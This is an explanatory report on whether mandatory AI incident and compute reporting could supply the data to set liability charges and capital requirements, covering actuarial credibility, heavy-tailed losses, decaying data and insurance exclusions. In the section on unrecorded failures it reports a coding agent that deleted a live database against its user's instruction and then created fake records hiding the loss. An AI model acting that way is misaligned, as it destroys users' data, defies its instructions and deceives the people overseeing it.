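# Mandatory incident and compute reporting before liability rules for advanced AI

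## What are reporting duties, liability charges and capital requirements, and why does their order matter?

Reporting duties for artificial intelligence (AI) legally require companies that build AI systems to give a public authority information about those systems. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or in which its developer lost control of it or failed to keep it secure. A compute report states how much computation was used to train a model. Several American states and the European Union already require incident reports of some kind, and Congress is considering a federal requirement.

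Reporting duties have become linked to the question of how to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. A government can leave that to the courts, which award damages after an accident. It can also collect a charge in advance, or require developers to keep a minimum amount of money in reserve. Because the government would have to decide how large the charge or reserve should be, one proposal is to require reports first, use them to estimate how much harm AI systems are likely to cause, and only then set the amounts.

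### How liability works

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Economists value it mainly because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Shavell (2005) expresses this mathematically in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The total expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimises this sum. If the company must pay *h* whenever the accident happens, it faces the same expected cost as society, so the level of care that minimises its own costs is also the best for society.

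Suppose that a developer's model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and that $1 billion of extra security would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The security is worth buying because it removes $5 billion of expected harm for $1 billion. A developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster, and could afford to, will buy the security because its expected costs fall from $15 billion to $11 billion, including the $1 billion for security.

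Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mostly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. In the simple model, both rules lead the developer to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, it buys the security because doing so frees it from liability altogether.

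Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they lead to. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the harm that its care fails to prevent, which in the example is 2 per cent of $500 billion, or $10 billion of expected harm. If the model would earn $4 billion, the developer compares that with the $1 billion it spends on security and goes ahead, although the full expected cost to society is $11 billion. Strict liability adds the $10 billion to the developer's own expected costs, provided that it has the money to pay.

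### The judgment-proof problem

Often a company cannot pay the damages that a court could award, which makes it judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. In the formula, *y*, the value of the company's assets, therefore replaces the harm *h*.

If a developer worth $50 billion caused a $500 billion disaster, it would lose $50 billion and the victims would bear the other $450 billion. The developer therefore weighs only a tenth of the harm when deciding whether to buy the extra security. The security would cost $1 billion but save the developer only 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million, so under strict liability the developer would not buy it. The purchase would pay off only if the developer were worth more than $100 billion.

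Negligence works better here, up to a point. Buying the security still frees the developer from liability, so the developer compares spending $1 billion for certain with a 3 per cent chance of losing $50 billion, and it buys. Once its worth drops below about $33 billion, it stops buying under this rule too. Shavell proves more generally that companies keep taking due care when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm, and stop when the shortfall is large enough. The result depends on courts setting the standard of care correctly.

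How far this describes real AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could pay $20 billion, chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, judged it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay, and entirely plausible that many start-ups would. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between because they might be able to raise the money from investors. These judgements rest on finances from mid-2025, which may have changed considerably since. Trout also thinks that other pressures, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, reduce safety spending more than a shortage of assets does.

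Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considers much larger events, using as reference points Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He concludes that no AI company could cover a sufficiently bad catastrophe alone. The two positions are closer than they first appear, since a company that can find $20 billion may still be nowhere near able to find $16 trillion. For harms on the scale of the pandemic, damages give a developer very little reason to take more care than it would take to save itself.

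### Collecting the money in advance

One way round the problem is a liability charge, a sum that a company pays in advance, set by the harm its activity is expected to cause. It might be a levy, a fee for a government promise to cover losses, or the premium on compulsory insurance. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage after the event, but it can easily pay the expected harm of $10,000 beforehand.

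The same arithmetic gives the invented developer a reason to add the extra security. Its charge would be $15 billion without the security and $10 billion with it. A company worth $50 billion can pay either sum, so spending $1 billion on security would save it $5 billion on the charge. But this works only if whoever sets the charge can see whether the security is in place. If the charge is the same either way, the developer saves nothing on it by being careful.

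Insurance shows this weakness most clearly. In return for a premium, an insurer promises to pay some or all of a company's losses, and a well-informed insurer will charge a safer customer less. Judgment-proof companies tend not to want insurance. In Shavell's example, a party with assets of $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of its premium for full cover would go towards losses it would never have paid. This reluctance is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. But an insured company also has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads the customer to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care, and none at all if the insurer cannot.

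A capital requirement obliges a company to hold a minimum amount of its own funds to absorb losses, as banks and insurers must. The company keeps the money unless something goes wrong, so the rule does not make it pay for expected harm. The rule ensures that the company has its own money at risk and that victims can claim compensation from it. If the law made the developer in the example hold $150 billion, the extra security would be worth buying even under strict liability.

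The drawback is that such a rule may exclude parties with low assets who ought to take part in an activity, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who would willingly have paid the $100,000 and might have run the plant reasonably well.

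### What somebody has to know first

The argument about order rests on the different information these instruments require. A court awarding damages under strict liability needs to know what harm occurred, which it finds out afterwards, while an official or insurer setting a charge needs to know the expected harm beforehand. The right charge for a $500 billion disaster with a 3 per cent probability is $15 billion, but if the probability is really 0.03 per cent, the right charge is $150 million. An official or insurer who cannot tell which probability is correct has no good way to set the charge.

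Setting a capital requirement also takes an estimate, but of how large a loss the company should be able to survive. That amount can differ enormously between two activities with the same expected harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar point about insurers, which must hold larger capital buffers when their losses are highly volatile.

A court that applies the negligence rule still has to form a view of the risk, because it cannot say how much care was reasonable without some idea of what that care would have achieved. But it does this one case at a time, after an actual accident, and no official has to publish a figure for the whole industry. Shavell also points out that expected harm is sometimes easier to measure than actual harm, especially when harm is hard to trace to its origin. AI may produce many such cases. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan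 and Anderljung, 2024) describes a criminal who uses an AI system to steal the bank login of a victim who never learns that AI was involved.

Still, a liability charge would be most useful for very large harms, where damages deter least, and those are the harms there is the least experience with. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. That leaves anyone setting a charge for a $500 billion disaster with no examples to work from.

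### What the reports would supply

Insurers normally estimate future losses from a loss history, which is a record of past harms with their number, size and cause. Incident reports supply the data for one. Laws define these incidents differently. The American laws on the most advanced models require reports of "critical safety incidents", while the EU AI Act uses the term "serious incidents". Some reporting systems also collect near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can be much more common than accidents, so they give analysts more data. American pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

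Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute reports contain no information about harm, and legislators use compute mostly to decide which companies a law covers. A "frontier developer" is usually one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call such thresholds often imperfect but necessary. Compute could also help to divide costs among companies. Friedman suggests using it, together with a model's parameter count and a company's AI revenue, in a formula for how risky each developer is.

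*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies' secrecy about their safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs, so disclosure could also strengthen ordinary lawsuits, even if nobody uses it to set a charge. But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company afraid of a negligence suit may avoid investigating or documenting its risks, in case the record later helps a plaintiff. The liability rules in force when reporting begins may therefore affect what companies report.

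### Three possible orders

"Before liability rules" means before new rules made for AI, because AI developers already face liability under existing law. Tort law, under which people sue for injuries and damage, imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, and van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this includes the companies building the most powerful models. A developer whose carelessness causes physical harm or property damage can be sued today. But there is little if any case law on general-purpose models, courts have mostly declined to treat software as a "product" unless it is part of a physical one, and it is unclear when a judge will hold a developer responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model.

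Under the sequence of report, estimate and charge, a government would first require incident and compute reports, then use them to estimate how often AI systems cause harm and how severe it is, and set charges or capital requirements once the estimates were good enough. A CSIS paper proposes a version of this, with an incident database first and a federal backstop, a government promise to cover losses above what private funds can pay, prepared in stages. (The research was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit, and the paper also recommends Fathom's scheme for licensed AI auditors.) A government that put liability first would change the rules on who pays without waiting for the data, and would leave courts to measure each harm as it came. A government could also do both at once, starting reporting together with a provisional charge based on expert judgement or on stand-ins for risk such as compute,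 and revising the charge as reports arrived.

Proposals in Washington in 2026 differ in whether they emphasize reporting or liability. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make developers of the largest models publish information, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March discussion draft would instead let people bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers whose systems harm them (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its AI agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents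 Liable for Hacking*).

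## How much data does it take to price a rare harm, and how long do the data stay useful?

The plan to collect reports first and set charges later depends on the reports eventually supporting an estimate of expected harm. For frequent and fairly inexpensive harms, such as a chatbot promising refunds that the company does not offer, a few months of reports could be enough. Collecting enough reports to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe would take centuries, and AI systems change so quickly that most of the reports would be out of date long before then.

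### From expected loss to a price

Insurers calculate expected loss by multiplying frequency, the number of losses in a period, by severity, the average cost of each. If an insurer covers AI customer-service agents at 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year, it expects ten losses costing $10 million in total, or $10,000 per company.

The premium has to be higher than $10,000 because the insurer must pay staff and hold capital for years with more than the average ten losses. Regulators usually set the minimum capital at a high quantile of the loss distribution, an amount that a year's losses have only a small chance of exceeding. European Union rules put that chance at 1 in 200. If the companies' losses are independent of one another, the insurer will face 19 losses or fewer in at least 199 years out of 200, so it needs $19 million. Premiums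 supply the expected $10 million and investors supply the other $9 million. If the investors want an 8 per cent return, the capital costs $720,000 a year, which brings the premium to $10,720 per company before office expenses.

Uncertainty about the frequency raises the price further. If the insurer thought each company's chance of a loss was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, its expected loss would still be $10 million, but it would need $25 million to meet the same standard. Better data can therefore make insurance cheaper even if the estimated risk stays the same.

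### Shared faults and heavy tails

Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and that the 1 per cent is the chance that a fault in that model hits all of them in the same year. Each company faces the same risk as before, and the insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. But it now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $1 billion to meet the 1-in-200 standard. Investors supply $990 million of that, and their return costs $79 million a year. This raises the premium to about $89,200 per company, almost nine times the expected loss.

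Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces many losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable, and identifies dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, as the clearest new obstacle. Three providers already account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues nevertheless think accumulation risk is low or manageable for now, because most deployments are narrow and insurers can refuse to cover losses that begin with the model provider, but they expect this to change quickly.

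A capital requirement based on a quantile also ignores losses rarer than its cut-off. If the shared fault had a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring instead of 1 per cent, the 1-in-200 rule would require no capital for the $1 billion loss. A regulator worried about a 1-in-1,000 disaster at an AI developer would have to choose a much higher quantile, where there are even fewer past losses from which to estimate the amount.

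Individual losses can cause the same problem if their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that huge losses are rare but still frequent enough to make up much of the total. A hypothetical industry might have 100 incidents a year that cost more than $1 million, with incidents ten times as large being only ten times as rare. Ten incidents a year would then cost more than $10 million, one would cost more than $100 million, and about one a century would cost more than $10 billion. Incidents costing between $1 million and $10 million would add about $230 million a year to expected losses, and so would incidents costing between $10 billion and $100 billion. A complete ten-year record would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no incident above $10 billion, so an analyst who averaged the record would probably miss the $230 million a year from the larger incidents.

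If incidents ten times as large were 100 times as rare, the total expected loss would be about $200 million a year, and incidents below $100 million would account for 99 per cent of it. A year or two of reports would then be a good guide to the expected loss. But small incidents look much alike in both industries, so an analyst needs to see large ones to tell which industry this is.

Nobody has shown how heavy the tail of AI losses is. Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits. A handful of lawsuits cannot establish the shape of a distribution, and wider use of AI alone would produce some larger cases. But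 if the tail is heavy enough, Trout and colleagues point out, selling more policies stops helping an insurer, because each new policy adds more to the possible catastrophic loss than its premium adds to the money available to cover it.

### What a clean record rules out

No AI developer has yet caused a $500 billion disaster, which is some evidence that such disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, *n* years without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

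The bound falls to 1 in 1,000 a year only when *n* reaches 3,000 developer-years, so five developers would each have to operate for about 600 years without a catastrophe. Four such years from five developers make 20 developer-years, which gives a bound of 15 per cent a year. For a $500 billion disaster, an annual rate of 15 per cent would justify a yearly charge of $75 billion per developer, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would justify $500 million. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with either rate, and with one low enough to justify almost no charge.

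If one catastrophe occurred during those 20 developer-years, the usual 95 per cent interval for the annual rate would run from about 0.1 per cent to 28 per cent. Legislators would have learned that the risk was real, but the top of the range would still be more than 200 times the bottom.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the five developers' risks are independent. Developers that train similar models in similar ways probably share weaknesses. If so, five clean years at all five companies provide less evidence about the risk than 25 clean years from companies with independent risks would.

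### How much weight to give the losses

Actuaries usually combine a loss record with a prior estimate, and they call the weight they give the record its credibility. The classical standard for full credibility, at which they can ignore the prior estimate, is 1,082 claims, because the observed frequency then has a 90 per cent chance of being within 5 per cent of the true one. The random error in a count of *n* independent events is about √*n*, so the relative error is about 1/√*n*. For 90 per cent probability, actuaries multiply this by 1.645, and 1.645/√*n* equals 0.05 when *n* is about 1,082.

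An insurer that received 100 claims a month about faulty chatbot advice would reach the standard in 11 months, while one that received 30 a year would need 36 years. The 1,082 claims are enough only to estimate frequency. To estimate total cost to the same precision, the actuary must multiply 1,082 by 1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the standard deviation of the loss size divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the insurer needs 10,820 claims. If the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, it has no finite standard deviation, and no number of claims would meet the standard.

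Below full credibility, a common formula for the weight on the observed rate is *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *n* is the amount of experience. *K* is larger when chance has more effect on the record or when customers' true rates are closer together. The new estimate is *Z* times the observed rate plus (1 − *Z*) times the prior rate. If *K* is 300 and a customer has run 100 AI agents for a year, *Z* is 100/400, or 0.25. If that customer had ten claims that year, and companies typically have four a year for every 100 agents, the insurer's new estimate for the customer is 5.5 claims a year, which attributes most of the excess to chance.

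The same formula shows roughly how far a short record could settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk. One expert might think the annual risk per developer is 0.1 per cent, and another might think it is 3 per cent. If each expert's uncertainty is about as large as their estimate, *K* is 1,000 for the optimist and about 33 for the pessimist. After 20 developer-years without a catastrophe, the optimist gives the record a weight of 2 per cent and barely changes their estimate. The pessimist gives it a weight of 38 per cent and lowers their estimate to 1.9 per cent. The gap between the estimates narrows only from 30-fold to 19-fold. For a $500 billion disaster, the optimist would now recommend a charge of $490 million and the pessimist $9.4 billion.

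A short record with no catastrophes would be some evidence against a very high estimate of the risk, but would do very little to confirm a low one. Any charge for catastrophic risk in the next decade would therefore depend mostly on the prior estimate. Such a charge could still be useful, since nuclear insurers also had to set prices before they had much experience of accidents. But even after collecting reports for a few years, the government would still have to choose whose prior estimate to use.

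### Can small incidents stand in for large ones?

Small, frequent incidents are easier to price because their count soon reaches 1,082, no single incident dominates the total, and they often affect unrelated customers in unrelated ways. A mandatory reporting system could probably support prices for this kind of harm within a year or two, provided the reports included costs and analysts knew how much people were using the AI systems.

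Near misses seem to offer a way to extend this to catastrophes. The annual rate of catastrophes equals the annual rate of near misses times the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. If developers have 200 near misses a year and one in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, the annual risk is 2 per cent. A rate of 200 near misses a year is easy to estimate well.

Near-miss reports improve the estimate of how often catastrophes occur only if the analyst has other evidence of how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe. If *m* near misses have occurred over *n* years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on that likelihood is 3/*m*, and the rate of near misses is *m*/*n* per year. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 3/*n* catastrophes per year, which the analyst could have calculated without any near-miss reports.

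Engineers estimate how often a near miss would become a disaster by examining the safeguards that remained. If three safeguards remained, and each fails independently one time in 20, all three will fail together one time in 8,000. If the same flaw would defeat all three, the figure is one in 20, so mistaking one case for the other would make the estimate wrong by a factor of 400.

The near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophes. Thousands of reports about agents deleting the wrong files may be very useful for predicting whether agents will someday delete something vital, but of little use for predicting whether a terrorist will get help with a biological weapon. And companies have to report a steady share of incidents. If reports double in a year, the danger may have doubled, or employees may have become more willing to report.

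### When the risk itself is changing

This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same while the data come in. That is roughly true of cars and house fires from one year to the next, but AI models have been gaining abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, tracks the speed of those gains with a measure called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

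METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Trout and colleagues, writing in July 2026, put it at roughly four months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities useful in AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

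The pace of AI improvement may still be rising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR spent more than two months examining data inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

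The trend has held up well to checking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

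The effect of this on losses is less clear. Trout and colleagues argue that new uses, safeguards and vulnerabilities appear about as fast as time horizons double, so loss data will quickly become outdated and insurers who hoard them will not keep an advantage for long. Their clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Even a complete record of AI losses up to March 2026 would have included none from a public model with that ability.

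They also describe a more direct estimate of the decay by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. The company built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. An insurer who applied the 2023 rate to 2025 use would have predicted about five times as many incidents as occurred. At that pace the rate halves about every ten months. The company warns that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident, so ten months is only a rough estimate. If the largest losses were growing over the same period, the old data would also have understated severity.

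### What a stream of ageing reports is worth

In a simple model, a report loses half its relevance every *h* months, so one that is *h* months old counts as half a current report. If *r* reports arrive each month indefinitely, together they are worth *r·h*/ln 2 current reports, or about 1.44 times *r·h*. With 100 reports a month and a half-life of four months, the authority would have received 12,000 reports after ten years, and they would be worth about 577 current ones.

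| Half-life of a report (*h*) | Value of 100 reports a month, in current reports | Monthly reports needed to reach 1,082 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 577 | 188 |
| 12 months | 1,731 | 63 |
| 24 months | 3,462 | 31 |

If reports lose half their value every four months, a steady flow of them builds up to half the total value it can ever have after four months, and seven-eighths after a year. So if 100 reports a month are too few to price a harm after one year, they will still be too few after ten. The authority would then have to collect more reports each month, for instance by requiring companies to report less serious incidents.

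The result is much worse for catastrophes. Years without a catastrophe also go out of date, so the *n* in 3/*n* levels off. With a half-life of 12 months, five developers can never accumulate more than the equivalent of 7.2 current developer-years, and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate never falls below about 0.4 a year for each developer. Even a ten-year half-life would leave it at about 4 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would require a half-life of more than 400 years.

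The half-life *h* is an assumption. METR's doubling time does not measure it, because a model that can do tasks twice as long does not make every past incident half as informative. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the time horizon therefore does not represent a fixed gain in ability, let alone a fixed change in risk.

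Different parts of the data probably age at different speeds. A court's award for a leaked medical file depends little on which model leaked it, so severity data for familiar harms may stay useful for years, and Trout and colleagues suggest using data from incidents that didn't involve AI. Data on how often a model leaks files may become useless as soon as its developer replaces it. Once reports existed, analysts could measure *h* for common harms by checking how well reports of different ages predicted the next few months. This is a modest reason to start collecting reports early, even if nobody yet uses them to set a charge.

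### Keeping the data current

Giving recent reports more weight keeps the estimate current but shrinks the effective sample. With 100 reports a month, if each report's weight halves every four months, the estimated frequency has a 90 per cent probability of being within about 7 per cent of the true one. If the weight halves every month, that margin widens to about 14 per cent. The shorter half-life is better only if the risk is changing that fast.

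Reports can also record the version of the model and the safeguards around it. Many businesses keep using an older model after its successor appears, so reports about the older model remain useful to their insurers. The safeguards matter at least as much. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had taken different precautions. But each extra detail divides the reports into smaller groups. If 577 reports covered ten model versions with four levels of safeguards each, there would be about 14 in each group, and the margin of error would be more than 40 per cent. Analysts would have to assume that the groups had something in common, which would bring back some of the averaging that the details were meant to avoid.

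Reports also need an exposure base, the quantity against which analysts measure losses. In the index described above, the number of incidents doubled each year while the danger per use fell by more than half. A regulator who saw only the incident reports would have concluded that AI was becoming more dangerous to use. Insurers often use a company's size or revenue as a proxy, but Trout and colleagues recommend measuring AI use directly, for example by the number of requests a company sends to a model.

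### Using test results instead of losses

A more ambitious remedy is to use tests in place of missing loss data. Trout and colleagues propose estimating expected loss by multiplying severity, probability and usage. The probability would come from performance evaluations, in which testers simulate ordinary use and count the failures. An insurer might run an airline's AI agent through 10,000 simulated conversations and find that it makes a false promise in 20. If the agent has a million real conversations a year, the insurer expects 2,000 false promises. If one in 50 leads to a claim, and claims average $500, the expected annual loss is $20,000.

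Tests have large advantages over loss records because they are fast and apply to the system the company is using now. Five developers would need 600 years to complete 3,000 trials if each trial were a year of operation, but the trials might take an afternoon if each were a conversation. If none of the 3,000 conversations produced a failure, the insurer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a million conversations a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures. The tests also do not measure what share of failures leads to a claim, which in the example affects the price as much as the failure rate does.

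To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause as much harm as it can. They say this bounds the upper end of the losses, which seems too strong. If testers persuade an agent to transfer $1 million to a stranger, the insurer knows that the worst case is at least that bad. If they fail, someone more skilful or patient may still succeed later.

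To learn how well such tests predict actual losses, analysts would need to compare test scores with later claims, and AI claims are still scarce. The available evidence concerns a related question, whether tests predict performance in real work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate at completing internal research tasks on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with extrapolations of METR's time horizons and concludes that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam thinks the gap is growing, and blames it partly on benchmarks that favour tasks with a clear-cut success or failure, whereas real work is messier.

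If Naam is right, an insurer who took failure rates from tests like METR's would set prices too low. OpenAI's figures also varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to train one. A test can be a good guide to one use of a system but not another, so simulations of a particular customer's business should predict failures better than general benchmarks. They also cost more, and somebody has to repeat them whenever the model changes.

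Cyber insurance offers some indirect support, because its underwriters have long tested customers' security. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and they partly credit careful selection and security requirements. But they chose those insurers for their low payouts, so some gap was inevitable, and luck and higher prices must explain part of it. Trout's company would also benefit if the industry accepted test-based pricing.

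For common failures, a regulator should be able to check how test results relate to losses. If developers and their customers filed test results before using a model and later reported incidents for the same version, the regulator could compare the two within a year or so. For catastrophes, there would be no incidents to compare with the tests, so the regulator would have to judge the tests by how closely they resembled the disaster it feared.

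## Why is there no shared loss history for AI?

Insurers do not have a good record of what small AI failures cost, even though these failures are frequent enough to price and businesses have used chatbots widely since 2023. AI developers, the businesses that use their models, insurers, courts and journalists each have only part of the information, and most of them have reasons to keep their part private.

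### Who holds which part

Suppose a bank's AI agent tells 300 customers the wrong fee for closing an account. The model's developer may have logs of the conversations but does not know the answers were wrong. The bank refunds the 40 customers who complain. Its insurer learns of the error only if the bank makes a claim. If one customer sues, the court has a file on that customer, and if a newspaper covers the suit, a public database may gain one entry. Anyone relying on the database would see one incident with no cost listed, although the agent gave 300 wrong answers.

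According to Trout and colleagues, each company has detailed records of its own failures but nothing on anyone else's. Academics and nonprofits can study the whole industry, but they rely on public information, which rarely has enough detail for pricing. Court files are also limited, because many AI lawsuits end in settlements with confidential terms and others take years to finish.

Some failures go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Ordinary software often crashes when it fails, whereas an AI agent may keep producing plausible but false answers. It can also make the damage harder to see. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes, then created about 4,000 fake records that concealed the loss.

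Insurers could pool their claims data, and in the United States the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows them to do so without breaking antitrust law. But an insurer that has paid more AI claims than its rivals can set prices more accurately, and it would lose that advantage by sharing its data. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information that might have led to lawsuits. They doubt that any voluntary scheme would persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses, and they want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents.

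They expect pooling data to be easier for AI than it was for cyber insurance, because much of the data is less sensitive. The rate at which a chatbot hallucinates, or presents false information as fact, neither helps an attacker nor identifies a customer. That is a good argument for sharing hallucination rates, but a much weaker one for sharing details of a flaw that would let an outsider take control of an agent. A bank also might not want to publish its chatbot's error rate.

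### AI losses in policies that never mention AI

Even an insurer that wanted to share its AI claims might be unable to find them. Most companies bought general policies for professional errors, cyberattacks or injuries to the public, and those policies usually neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. The broker Aon estimated that it accounted for over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers did not have AI in mind when they set the premiums, so nobody has paid specifically for the risk.

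Silent coverage also leads insurers to record AI losses under other categories. If a law firm files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, its insurer may pay the claim and record it as professional negligence. If criminals use a fake video of an executive to obtain a bank transfer, the insurer may record a crime. Leung and colleagues point out that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure, depending on the description. To build a loss history, insurers would have to reread old claims in several departments to find the ones that involved AI.

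Many insurers are trying to remove AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

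The 80 per cent is a share of requests, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal when companies next renew their policies.

If insurers exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, they will have fewer mislabelled claims but also fewer claims overall. A business without cover for an AI loss pays for it alone, and no insurer records it. Policies written specifically for AI would produce much better data, because every claim would be labelled correctly. But they are still a small part of the market, and CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

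Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions to map who covers what. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material such as product pages and regulatory filings. They found a visible position in only 461. Insurers advertised cover in just over half of those, excluded the threat in a fifth, and left the answer unclear in the rest. Leung and colleagues treat the share with cover as an upper bound, because insurers may advertise more cover than their contracts provide. The map gives no information about what insurers have paid.

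### What insurers and their customers believe

Without claims data, most of the evidence on whether AI is insurable comes from expert judgement and surveys. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that Berliner set out in 1982. Five of them concern the losses:

- whether they occur at random
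- how large a single loss could be
- how large the average loss is
- how often losses occur
- how much more the customer knows about the risk than the insurer does

Two more concern whether premiums are adequate and affordable and whether customers would accept the limits on cover. The last two concern consistency with public policy and with the law. Jia and colleagues found the most serious problems in the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in knowledge between customer and insurer.

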